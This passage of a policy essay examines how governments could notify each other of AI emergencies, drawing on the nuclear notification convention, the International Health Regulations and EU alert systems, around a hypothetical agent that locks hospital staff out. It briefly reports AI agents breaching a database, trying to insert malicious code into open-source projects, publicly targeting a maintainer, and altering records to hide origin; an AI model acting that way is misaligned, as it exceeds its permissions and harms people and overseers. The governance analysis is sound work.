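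Allied institutes would see an American model accurately following strange instructions from a Chinese one, while engineers in China would see their model producing sensible plans that something else was carrying out wrongly. While the hospitals stayed locked, each side could reasonably blame the other's product or even suspect sabotage.

A hypothetical example shows how much splitting evidence between two networks could weaken a warning. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a cluster of hospital lockouts has a common AI fault behind it, so the odds are 1 to 99. Each network then finds evidence that is ten times likelier with such a fault than without one. Working alone, each network raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. If the two pooled their evidence, and the two sets of clues were independent, the odds would be 100 to 99, or slightly better than even. An official who wouldn't wake a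 minister at 9% might well do so at 50%. The gain would be smaller if both networks were relying on the same news reports.

Supporters of allied networks can reply that the planned US-China channel would join the two halves, and that one line between two well-informed capitals is much easier to build than a merger of their networks. But with each side at 9%, neither has a "serious incident" to announce. The channel would therefore need to carry questions as well as warnings, so that an American official could ask whether Chinese hospitals were seeing the same thing. Some of the American evidence might also come from Britain or Canada, and Washington could need their consent before passing it on.

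### When neither leading power is the source

The reply is weaker if the faulty system comes from a third country. No public case has yet tested the arrangements in this situation, but two hypothetical cases show the difficulty.

Suppose first that the developer is French. France belongs to the G7, the EU and the network of institutes, so its officials would know whom to call in allied governments. Washington might hear within hours, but Beijing might not, because Bessent described the US-China channel as covering each side's own models. France could call Beijing directly, which would probably be faster than asking Washington to relay the message. WAICO's other members would then depend on Beijing to tell them.

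If the developer were Brazilian, Brazilian officials would have no agreed AI contact point in either camp. Brazil helped found WAICO, but it has no published procedure for sending an alert through it. Brazil is not one of the ten members of the institutes' network, and it was a guest at the G7 ministers' meeting in October only for the session on protecting children online. The session on AI security was for the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Brazilian officials could still telephone embassies one by one.

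Washington and Beijing might then each learn of the fault from their own hospitals. Each could still use their channel to tell the other that the agent was not its own, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But they would not learn from the channel where the agent came from or how to stop it.

On 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He wanted lessons from serious incidents to spread beyond one country or company. A pilot for learning from past failures may be too slow for an emergency, but it could at least establish whom to contact in each country.

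An allied network could also accept alerts from non-members through a public contact point. The allies could do this without revealing any secrets, and they would hear sooner about faults that began outside the network. A non-member such as Brazil could reach the contact point at any hour, but it would still have no right to hear what the allies found out.

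## The case for a duty to notify every state

A universal notification duty would give countries outside the bilateral channels and allied networks, such as Brazil, a right to hear about an AI emergency wherever it began. Universalists, who would establish this duty first, argue that one update to an AI product can reach all of a company's customers on the same night, so nobody can list in advance the governments that will need a warning.

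Two events from 2026 support the case for notifying every state. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. GovAI also mentions that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Programmers everywhere copy open-source code into their own products, so if the agents had succeeded, the malicious code could have reached countries that have never dealt with the agents' developer.

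A government can't protect people from a fault it hasn't heard of. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at a UN summit on AI safety there in November that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a lab's models in an emergency. The switch would do little good at the start of an emergency if nobody told Barbados about it. A warning also costs much less to provide than a kill switch.

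Rich countries would also receive warnings. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Some faults will therefore appear first in countries outside any allied network, and a universal duty to notify would bring in those reports.

The last part of the argument is about legitimacy. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, says that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). If ten rich states wrote the definition of a serious incident, they would probably base the threshold on their own experience. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a fault that closed every hospital on the island might look small to an official in Washington counting patients. This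 argument seems stronger for giving every state a say in the definitions than for sending every state the alerts. D's patients benefit from a warning whether or not D helped to draft the rules, although D's officials may be more willing to trust a system they had a part in.

### What the calls of 2026 ask for

Several prominent people made parts of this case at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He also said in his speech (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*) that developers must "monitor and report all security incidents" and that the world needs "a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism". He presented the second request as part of holding companies to account. He did not say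 who would receive the reports, or whether a government that received one would have to tell the others.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for systems to report and classify incidents quickly and accurately, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also asked for secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about new threats. An allied network would satisfy that second request, so Altman's speech only partially supports the universalists. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closer to their position by proposing global testing standards and a notification system for AI incidents "significant to global security". Stolen model weights would probably qualify, but it is less clear that locked hospitals in D would.

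Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents breached in July. He suggested making it mandatory to share full agent traces, which record each step an agent took. Investigators would find these valuable, but a duty officer could hardly read them in the first hour.

Two wider meetings paid less attention to incidents. One was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on the subject, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Delegations came from 163 countries, and Guterres later noted that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from a civil society project, lists the summary's recurring themes as the gaps between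 countries in AI, investment in skills and computing power, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. Incident notification is not on that list. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027.

The UN co-hosted the November summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on the 23rd. Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He argued that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. But a UN News Service article carried by allAfrica lists the framework's elements as safety measures, testing, safeguards and standards, transparency, independent oversight, and support for countries that need it, so a duty to notify would have to fit under transparency. The summit's document, the Bridgetown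 Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted stronger institutions for responding to AI risks.

As published or reported, none of these calls sets a deadline for one government to warn the others. They mostly concern reports from companies and lessons learned afterwards. The pilot that Singapore's prime minister proposed in October would be voluntary, and the expert talks to follow have no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The wording for a duty between states has to come from older treaties, two of which are especially useful.

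### Chernobyl and the nuclear convention

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the plant, on Sunday afternoon but told no foreign government. On Monday morning a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor. After other stations found the same contamination and the wind direction suggested it came from the Soviet Union, Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none. Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences at about nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

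In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, had issued guidelines on reporting such an accident, but they were voluntary. That is a reason to be cautious about voluntary AI schemes, although a government as secretive as the Soviet one might have ignored a treaty too.

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. It requires states to give notice when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. It covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, transport and several other civilian uses. States may choose whether to report accidents outside the list, such as those involving nuclear weapons, but the five recognised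 nuclear powers have declared that they intend to report such accidents too.

Article 2 requires the state where the accident happened to notify, "forthwith", the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected, giving the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then promptly send the information those states need to limit the damage, such as the likely cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. It can contact the affected states directly or through the IAEA, but it must always tell the IAEA.

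Article 4 requires the IAEA to pass the first notice immediately to all parties to the convention, all its own members, other states that may be affected and relevant international organisations. It passes on the detailed information only to parties, members or organisations that ask for it. The state that supplied the details can mark them as confidential, which restricts their use. Each party and the IAEA must keep a contact point available at all times.

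Under an AI version of these rules, A could still call B first at half past three. It would also have to call the hub immediately, and the hub would have to tell D that A's agent was locking hospital staff out. D could then ask for the details. A would have no right to decide that D can wait until Monday, which is the main attraction of the nuclear model for an excluded state.

The nuclear precedent transfers badly to AI in one respect, which is identifying the states affected. A government with a damaged reactor can use the weather forecast to work out which neighbours are at risk. After an AI failure, A would need the company's list of customers, and if the model's weights were free to download, there would be no such list. An AI notification duty should therefore rely more on the hub's message to everyone than on A's guess about who is affected.

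"Forthwith" is also vague. An official who wanted to wait for the engineers' report could argue that notification was not yet possible, even though the word sounds faster than any deadline in hours.

### What the health regulations add

The International Health Regulations are more precise about when the duty to notify begins. They bind almost every state, although Taiwan has no seat in the system and some governments have left the World Health Organization (WHO), which runs it. States rewrote the regulations in 2005, after China was slow to report the respiratory disease SARS.

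An annex to the regulations contains a flowchart, the decision instrument, which health officials use to decide whether to notify. For smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new type of human influenza, and SARS, a single case is enough. A second list, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, sends officials to four questions. So does any other event that might concern other countries, even if nobody knows the cause:

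- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO.

The hospital lockout would easily pass an AI version of this test because it is serious and unexpected and has already spread. Officials applying the test at four in the morning would not need to know why the agent was changing passwords. The flowchart that Gomez and colleagues designed for AI incidents has a similar structure, with theft of model weights in place of smallpox.

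Under the regulations, national authorities should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and they then have 24 hours to notify the WHO. In the hospital case, the company called A's government at three on Saturday morning, so A could wait until three on Tuesday morning and still be on time. Moscow took less than those 72 hours to admit to Chernobyl. Officials may need two days to investigate a strange fever in a remote district, but the maker of a faulty agent can often see at once what the agent is doing. An AI duty that copied the health limits would be too slow for the cases that matter most, even if states always met those limits.

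The rules on verification are more useful. The WHO can act on reports from sources other than the affected state, such as doctors or newspapers, but it must first ask that state to confirm them. Within 24 hours, the state must reply or acknowledge the request and supply whatever information it has. The WHO then offers to help assess the danger. If the state declines, the WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk is great enough to justify it. Governments must also tell the WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a risk outside their own territory, if infected travellers or contaminated goods have carried it across a border.

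Under rules like these, D could report its own locked hospitals to the hub on Saturday morning. The hub would ask A about the agent, and A would have to answer by Sunday, even if nobody in its government wanted to say anything.

Confidentiality is the part of the WHO system least favourable to excluded states. The WHO uses a state's notification to check the facts and offer help, but it generally does not pass the notification on to other states without agreement. It may do so if it has declared an international emergency, if it has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries, if control measures are unlikely to work or the state cannot carry them out, or if the movement of people and goods calls for immediate international measures. Even then, the WHO at first sends the information to governments in confidence.

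This would hardly matter for the lockout, because the fault is already in four countries. It would matter more for stolen weights that nobody has used yet. A would tell the hub, but the hub would find no confirmed spread, and D might hear nothing for weeks. Under the nuclear rules, the hub would have to send D the first notice immediately.

The health rule has a purpose, though. A country that reports an outbreak risks losing tourists and exports, and a delay in sharing the report gives it a little time to check the facts. A's government would have a similar fear, since many countries might quickly drop its company's agent. Even so, an AI duty would do better to follow the nuclear rule for the first notice, keep that notice short, and allow confidentiality only for the details that follow. It should take the flowchart and the hub's right to ask questions from the health regulations.

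### The release that no state reported

Neither treaty can force a government to admit to an accident. In late September and early October 2017, laboratories across Europe found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, in their air filters. Reactors produce many radioactive substances together, so finding ruthenium alone suggested that the source was not a reactor accident. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether they knew of an event that might explain it, and none reported one.

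France's radiation safety institute concluded in November that the source probably lay between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service then published figures showing that levels at a station near Mayak, a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, had been almost a thousand times those of the month before. Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, denied there had been an accident, and a commission it set up suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere. In a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Olivier Masson and colleagues used more than 1,300 measurements to trace the release to the southern Urals, most likely to a late stage of reprocessing, but no state has ever formally notified others of it.

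Russia is a party to the nuclear convention, but its failure to notify was not clearly a breach. The duty applies only if the release could affect safety in another state, and Masson and colleagues describe the levels in Europe as innocuous. The state that has the accident also makes the first judgement about its importance, which gives an embarrassed government an incentive to find that nothing significant has happened. An AI duty with a similar threshold would have the same weakness, and loss of control without visible harm would be the easiest incident to leave unreported. Listing some incidents that states must always report, as the health regulations do for smallpox, would remove much of that discretion.

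The 2017 case still offers some support for universal notification. Because the IAEA had a list of contact points and a recognised role, it could put the same question to dozens of governments within days, and there was then a record of any that did not reply. The convention may also work better in grave accidents than in minor ones, because grave accidents are harder for a government to hide, though one mild case can't establish this.

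An AI emergency may be harder to detect and trace than a nuclear one. Europe could learn of the ruthenium without Russia's cooperation because the wind carried it to filters in many countries. The metal's age and purity then helped scientists identify the kind of plant it came from. An AI agent may work through rented servers in several countries and alter its records, so a victim could see the damage without learning whose agent caused it. The nuclear convention instructs the IAEA to help states that have no nuclear programme, but border a state that does, look into setting up radiation monitoring. For AI, the equivalent would be training and equipment that let D examine a suspicious agent itself, which makes the Bridgetown appeal for investment more relevant to emergencies than its wording suggests.

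### American opposition, and whether to start without Washington

The largest political obstacle is that the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, rejects global rules. At the September meeting of the Security Council, Kratsios, the White House adviser who warned against a drift towards global governance, argued that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). France, which chaired the meeting, wanted states to write rules together within the UN. Russia's representative also resisted global rules, arguing that each state should decide for itself how to control AI.

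President Trump restated the American position on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool notes, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The first version would apply just as well to a California law, while the second would fit a refusal of UN rules in particular. Both report that he opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology. He also told the meeting that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

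Neither version mentions notification, and universalists can argue that a duty to report an accident doesn't control what anyone builds. A company could still train any model, and its government would have to tell others only if something went badly wrong. The United States accepts such a duty for nuclear accidents, as a party to the 1986 convention. It has also agreed in principle to a channel with its main rival for AI incidents. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but that account includes no safety mechanism agreed by the leaders.

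This reply is sound but incomplete, because it understates what the duty would require. A serious duty between states would need a law obliging American companies to report emergencies to their government promptly, and the administration might well call that regulation. The looser channel planned with Beijing carries less of this burden.

An AI convention could also begin without the United States. The nuclear convention needed the consent of only three states to come into force and remained open to all the others. There seem to be enough candidates for an AI equivalent. In September, Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint statement at the UN calling for stronger oversight of AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Staffing an office around the clock is harder than calling for oversight, but even five or six of these countries could agree on definitions,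 open a hub and test it. The United States could join later, for example after an election or an accident.

Until the United States joined the convention, the hub would have to learn of most American faults from the countries they reached. If A were outside the convention, D could report its locked hospitals and every member could be on guard within the hour. The hub could ask A what was wrong, but A would have no duty to reply. The first country affected would get no warning, as Sweden got none in 1986.

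## The case for joining the layers, and how an alert would pass between them

Each kind of channel has a weakness that another could make up for. The line between Washington and Beijing is quick but leaves out every other country. Allied institutes can test a faulty agent overnight, but they may hold only half the evidence. A hub can reach everyone, but officials will hesitate over a message that 193 governments will read. If the three were joined, A could use them all on the same night, and the work done in one would improve the warnings in the others.

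In the hospital lockout, A's officials would ring B and explain that a product from their own country was causing the trouble by accident. They could then report to the hub without fearing that B would see the notice without warning and suspect a cover story. C's institute would look for the cause, and A would include the result in its next notice. D might report that its hospitals were locked out an hour before A's, which neither B nor the allies could have known. The engineers might then look for the cause somewhere else.

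Joining the layers also gives a warning a second route. China left American calls unanswered in 1999 and 2001, and no bilateral agreement can make a leader answer. If A must also report to the hub, B's contact point gets the notice even if B's leader doesn't answer. Suppose the direct line fails in one emergency out of five and the hub in one out of ten. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in one emergency out of fifty. In practice they would often be related, because a government that wants to hide an accident will use neither.

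All of this depends on a rule. Without one, A's officials will do what their agreement with B requires and may treat anything more as a favour they can delay. Governments discussed the same problem in the nineteenth century, when they were trying to get warnings of cholera. Villarreal (2022), in *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State*, recounts that Italy's delegate to an 1881 conference in Washington wanted legal rules to make clear what each state had to report and to assure each state that the others were reporting too. European governments agreed the first binding duty to notify in 1893, but Villarreal finds that governments still conceal outbreaks for fear of embarrassment or of how other countries will react.

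### How far the proposals for AI go

The AI proposals discussed so far supply parts of a joined system, but none links all three layers. The Asia Society expects the US-China talks to produce a "layered and flexible architecture" over at least one to two years, but its layers are all within that bilateral arrangement: technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight by security and diplomatic officials, and narrow confidence-building measures that would first address the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology.

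These layers mostly concern relations between Washington and Beijing. The Asia Society hopes the institutions the two countries build for their dialogue will eventually become the foundation of a global organisation, and Elmgren and Koh leave room for more members later, but neither offers a rule for telling a third country about an incident. Gomez and colleagues work out which incidents deserve an international response, but their flowchart doesn't assign incidents to particular channels.

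The details therefore have to come mainly from older alert systems. The European Union runs three useful ones, for infectious disease, radiation and unsafe food. In each, close partners share warnings quickly among themselves while also dealing with other countries through the World Health Organization, the IAEA or trade.

A joined system needs five rules. A trigger determines which incidents a government must pass on, and a deadline determines how soon. A content rule lists what the message must include. A consent rule determines who may object to passing it on, and a default determines what happens if they object or don't reply.

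### The trigger

The flowchart that Gomez and colleagues designed is a detailed attempt at a trigger for AI. Officials work through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident are officials of that?
2. Do existing rules exempt it, as they may for military uses?
3. Did a model help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
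4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, officials assess them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require more than one country?
7. Will permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

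The third criterion alone is enough for international coordination, as is severe harm that takes several countries to contain. Other states receive information or support after near misses, and after less severe incidents that matter across borders. Anything else gets no international response. The designers chose the criteria from 27 candidates, keeping those that recurred in other fields' alert rules and that officials could apply with limited information.

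This works well for some of the ten test incidents. A spying campaign by hackers linked to the Chinese state, who used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries, went straight to coordination. Two Russian influence operations also reached coordination, because each formed a pattern, crossed borders and did damage that was hard to reverse.

In the flowchart, two incidents led to information or support. One was the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, which others could have used to do great harm. The other was a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer for rejecting its work. The flowchart excluded the ricin and military cases described earlier, as well as an allegation that OpenAI had failed to tell the authorities about a user who later carried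 out a school shooting. AI might have helped to detect that danger, but it had not caused it.

Two of the five incidents that reached coordination did so only as groups. One was the sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. The other was the psychological harm among chatbot users. By the scale's figures, neither rose above level 3 in any single category of harm. Gomez and colleagues forwarded both because of their combined severity, but the scale had no method for adding up harm across categories. A duty officer who followed the figures strictly might have forwarded neither.

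Grouping raises a harder problem in the hospital case. At half past three, A knows only about its own hospitals, and a few lockouts might score level 3. Thirty lockouts in four countries would be severe, but A can't count the other countries' lockouts until those countries report them, so the trigger would depend on reports from the countries it was supposed to warn. A hub could avoid this by accepting reports of less serious incidents and looking for the pattern itself. It should also accept reports from journalists and intelligence agencies, because one of the Russian operations left no sign in the AI companies' own data.

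Numerical thresholds would be easier to check, and Gomez and colleagues compare two sets of them. California's SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. DORA, the EU's law on technology failures in finance, sets lower thresholds for several effects, including 100,000 affected clients, an interruption of more than 24 hours and disruption in two member states. Some of these figures are useless in the first hours, when nobody can yet show that an interruption will last a day. Legal tests can be just as awkward. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado cite the EU AI Act's reference to infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which is hard to apply under time pressure unless someone has defined it beforehand.

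EU health law handles uncertainty better. The regulation on cross-border health threats, as published by EUR-Lex, requires national authorities to send an alert when a threat meets three conditions. The threat must be unusual, dangerous, fast-growing or too large for one country to manage; affect more than one member state; and require a coordinated response. Almost every part of this test is met if the threat "may" have the effect described. The lockout would probably meet the test at half past three, before anyone had counted the affected hospitals.

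The simplest trigger is in the EU's radiation system, ECURIE, which member states set up after Chernobyl. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987* (1987) requires a member state to notify the others when it decides on widespread measures to protect its own public in a radiological emergency, whether from an accident at home or dangerous radiation from an unknown source. Officials don't have to judge whether the accident will matter abroad, a judgement that weakened the nuclear convention in the ruthenium case. The Soviet Union was never part of ECURIE, but its evacuation of Pripyat would have met the requirement for notification more than a day before Moscow admitted to the accident.

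The EU's food alert system similarly requires members to report measures such as recalling a product to protect consumers' health, according to the European Commission. An AI version could require a notice whenever a government ordered or advised its own hospitals, banks or power companies to disconnect an AI system for safety reasons. A could hardly deny having told its hospitals to switch the agent off, even if it could argue for hours about whether the lockout was "serious".

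However, this trigger would miss a government that took no steps to protect anyone. It would also miss one whose company had lost its model weights, since there might be nothing to switch off. It would be sensible to also require states to always report the incidents covered by the third criterion on Gomez and colleagues' list. The rest of the flowchart could then help officials with the cases in between.

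### The clock

The simplest way to prevent one layer from delaying another is to require governments to alert both at the same time. Under EU health law, national authorities that notify the WHO of a possible international emergency must "simultaneously" send an alert through the EU's own system if the EU regulation covers that kind of threat. This duty applies as long as the two systems are not fully connected. If they were, one message could presumably serve for both.

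This rule protects the smaller group, because France can't tell the WHO on Saturday and leave Germany to hear about it on Monday. But an alert within the EU doesn't by itself require a notice to the WHO. That duty comes from the health regulations, which have their own test, so some threats may reach the EU's system without reaching the WHO's.

For AI, the excluded states need the reverse of the EU rule. Whenever A alerted B or its allies to an incident that met the trigger, it would have to notify the hub at the same time. Governments would find this less natural than the EU rule, because it gives outsiders the same standing as allies. But A's staff would only have to do what European health officials already do, which is to send news of one event to two places at once.

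A requirement to send alerts "simultaneously" has a loophole, because a government that sends none still complies. A deadline in hours closes this loophole. *Article 2 Alert notifications in the EWRS*, a rule made under an earlier EU health law, gave states 24 hours to send an alert after becoming aware of a threat, and did not let them wait for missing information.

The food system gives them longer. The January 2020 version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1715* (2019) requires a national contact point to send an alert without undue delay and within 48 hours of learning of the risk. The Commission then has 24 hours to check it and pass it to the rest of the network. If A's contact point learned of the lockout at three on Saturday morning, and both it and the Commission used all the time allowed, A's partners would hear at three on Tuesday morning.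 The WHO's rules give a state the same 72 hours to assess and notify, and the food system's limit is too slow for the same reason.

The food system's arrangements for nights and weekends are a better model. Every national contact point must have an officer on duty at all hours. Outside office hours, an officer who sends an alert must also phone the Commission's emergency number and name the countries concerned. The Commission must then phone those countries. Early on a Saturday, these calls would help D's patients more than a 48-hour deadline would.

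A reporting deadline for AI emergencies could combine the two approaches. State A would notify the hub when it first alerted another government or within a few hours of finishing its assessment, whichever came first. The nuclear convention already works partly this way, since it lets a state warn affected neighbours directly but also requires it to tell the IAEA.

### The content, and a format that both layers can read

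If each layer used its own form, A's duty officer would spend the first hour of the emergency copying facts from one form to another. Nuclear officials had this problem. In 1992 the IAEA published a data structure for reporting accidents, which its own system and ECURIE both used. In 2000 it introduced simpler forms, which many countries adopted in their arrangements with neighbours, but ECURIE kept the older structure. A plan to replace both with one format began in 2004. Experts had a draft by 2009, and the IAEA's *International Radiological Information Exchange (IRIX) Format* (2020) describes the finished version.

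An IRIX report can have up to twelve sections, of which only one is compulsory. That section gives the sender, the time, a unique number, and whether the report concerns a real event, an exercise, a test or routine data. The others cover matters such as the event, the release, the weather, casualties, protective measures and radiation readings. Officials can immediately send what they know and add the rest in later reports. Each later report can update or withdraw an earlier one by referring to its number.

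The unique number is especially useful in a joined system, where C might receive A's report through both the allied network and the hub. C can tell from the number that these are two copies of one report. Without it, C might count them as separate pieces of evidence. In the earlier example of two networks that pooled their clues, independent evidence raised the chance of a common fault from 9% to about 50%. If C made the same calculation with one clue that had arrived twice, it would wrongly raise its estimate from 9% to about 50%.

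Three other features of IRIX would suit AI:

- A section for requests lets the sender ask recipients for information, so the same format can carry a question when A is not yet sure enough to send a warning.
- Only the country where an event occurred is meant to fill in the section that describes it, while other countries report the effects they see. D could therefore report locked hospitals without accusing anyone.
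- Senders can mark a report as fit for the public or for authorities only.

The mark covers the whole report, so A would have to put sensitive details in a separate report. That requirement is reasonable because it would make officials decide early which facts other countries need.

The format is widely used. According to the IAEA's *Emergency notification and reporting*, the agency's secure emergency website accepts IRIX reports and has more than 1,000 registered users from over 150 countries. One of the format's first uses was to connect that website with ECURIE's. Officials in ECURIE and the larger IAEA system can therefore exchange reports without retyping them, but the common format does not oblige anyone to send them. The 1987 decision that set up ECURIE leaves its members' other treaty duties unchanged and does not itself require them to notify the IAEA.

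An AI format would be harder to write. Physicists agree on how to measure radiation, but AI companies do not yet describe harm in the same terms. Gomez and colleagues point out that OpenAI counts users with "risk factors" for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", and that these categories overlap but do not match. Officials could start with a single page that avoids these disputes. It would give the product and version, what the system is doing, when and where it started, what to switch off, and how to reach someone who knows more.

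A content rule should also protect officials who send incomplete reports. ECURIE lists nine kinds of information, from the cause of the accident to the state of drinking water, but requires them only "as far as practicable and appropriate". Under the food rules, missing information must not unduly delay an alert. An officer who has only three facts about the lockout should be able to send just those.

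### Consent, and what happens without it

A's government may not want the alert to travel any further, perhaps because the company fears for its sales. ECURIE only partly deals with this. The European Commission must immediately forward what it receives to all the other member states, but a state can restrict the use of information by providing it in confidence. The Council of the European Communities set no time limit on that restriction and named nobody who could lift it. In a joined system for AI emergencies, a gap like this could leave D uninformed without anyone breaking a rule.

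Villarreal notes that the WHO's 1969 rules required it to share all the epidemiological information it received with every national health administration. Under the present rules, the WHO generally needs a state's agreement before it passes on a notification, with exceptions for the gravest cases. States had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever under the older rules, but now they must report almost any dangerous event. They may have agreed to report so much more partly because the WHO would keep their reports confidential.

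Food law comes closest to what an excluded state would want. When an alert concerns a product that came from, or went to, a country outside the system, the European Commission must inform that country without undue delay. Its implementing rules do not require the consent of the member state that raised the alarm. *Article 50 Rapid alert system* (2020), part of the EU's general food law, likewise requires the Commission to give "appropriate information" to a country that has received a notified product. For example, if French inspectors find dangerous bacteria in a cheese that was also shipped to Morocco, France tells the Commission, which must then tell Morocco.

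Morocco gets this warning because the cheese is there, and it needs neither an alliance with France nor an invitation to join the network. Under the same rule, the hub would have to inform D if the company had sold its agent to hospitals there. The rule depends on records of where each product went, so the hub would have to notify every state about a model that anyone can download.

The food rules also require the Commission to pass on notices about health risks, but let it choose whether to pass on notices about food fraud and simple breaches of the rules. An alert system for AI could similarly require warnings of immediate danger to be passed on, while making it optional to pass on notices about companies' paperwork.

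The comparison has limits. EU governments had given the Commission wide powers over trade long before they let it send these warnings, and no AI hub has such powers. Warnings about dangerous cheese also rarely involve state secrets, so a government will give up its veto over them more easily than its veto over news of a model that can break into banks. The word "appropriate" is also vague, so a brief message might satisfy the law without helping the recipient much.

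None of the three European systems contains all five rules in the form that AI would need. The most important addition would be a default for when A refuses consent or says nothing. A could withhold sensitive details, but once the deadline passed, the hub would send every state a short notice identifying the product, the danger and the protective step. If ministers wanted to hold back one of those facts, they would have to say which one, give a reason and accept an end date for the restriction.

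Releasing notices by default would also help when nobody is refusing to release them. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the officials who understand the models best often lack authority and those with authority often can't evaluate a model. Within the US government, CAISI has the most experience testing models, but it can only make recommendations, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. If release needs approval, someone has to find both kinds of official, possibly on a weekend, and get them to agree. With automatic release, the notice goes out unless somebody with authority stops it.

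Originator control needs similar care. If C's institute finds the cause, A may need C's consent to include that finding in its notice. A can avoid this by limiting the short notice to what its own officials and companies have seen, then sending the allies' findings once the allies agree.

### A delay of 51, 25 or 13 hours

An example with invented figures shows how much these rules could matter. Suppose the hospital fault is harder to recognise. The company sees the first signs at 1 a.m. on Saturday but takes six hours to report to A's government. Officials need four hours to assess the report, then spend two hours in an exchange with B and twelve consulting their allies. Approval to release a warning more widely takes another 24 hours, and the hub needs three to check, translate and send it.

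If A finishes each step before it starts the next, D waits for all of them. If the warning is released automatically twelve hours after the assessment, the talks with B and the allies can continue without holding it up. If A sends the hub a short notice as soon as the assessment ends, D waits only for the company, the assessment and the hub.

| Step (illustrative hours) | One step after another | Automatic release | Short notice at once |
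|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Company reports to A's government | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A assesses the report | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Exchange with B | 2 | in parallel | in parallel |
| Consultation with allies | 12 | in parallel | in parallel |
| Approval to release | 24 | not needed | not needed |
| Wait before automatic release | none | 12 | none |
| Hub checks and sends | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **D learns after** | **51** | **25** | **13** |

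D hears at 4 a.m. on Monday under the step-by-step procedure, at 2 a.m. on Sunday under automatic release, and at 2 p.m. on Saturday with the short notice. If D's hospitals are due to install the faulty update at noon on Sunday, the step-by-step warning arrives 16 hours after the installation. Automatic release gives them ten hours to cancel it, and the short notice gives them 22.

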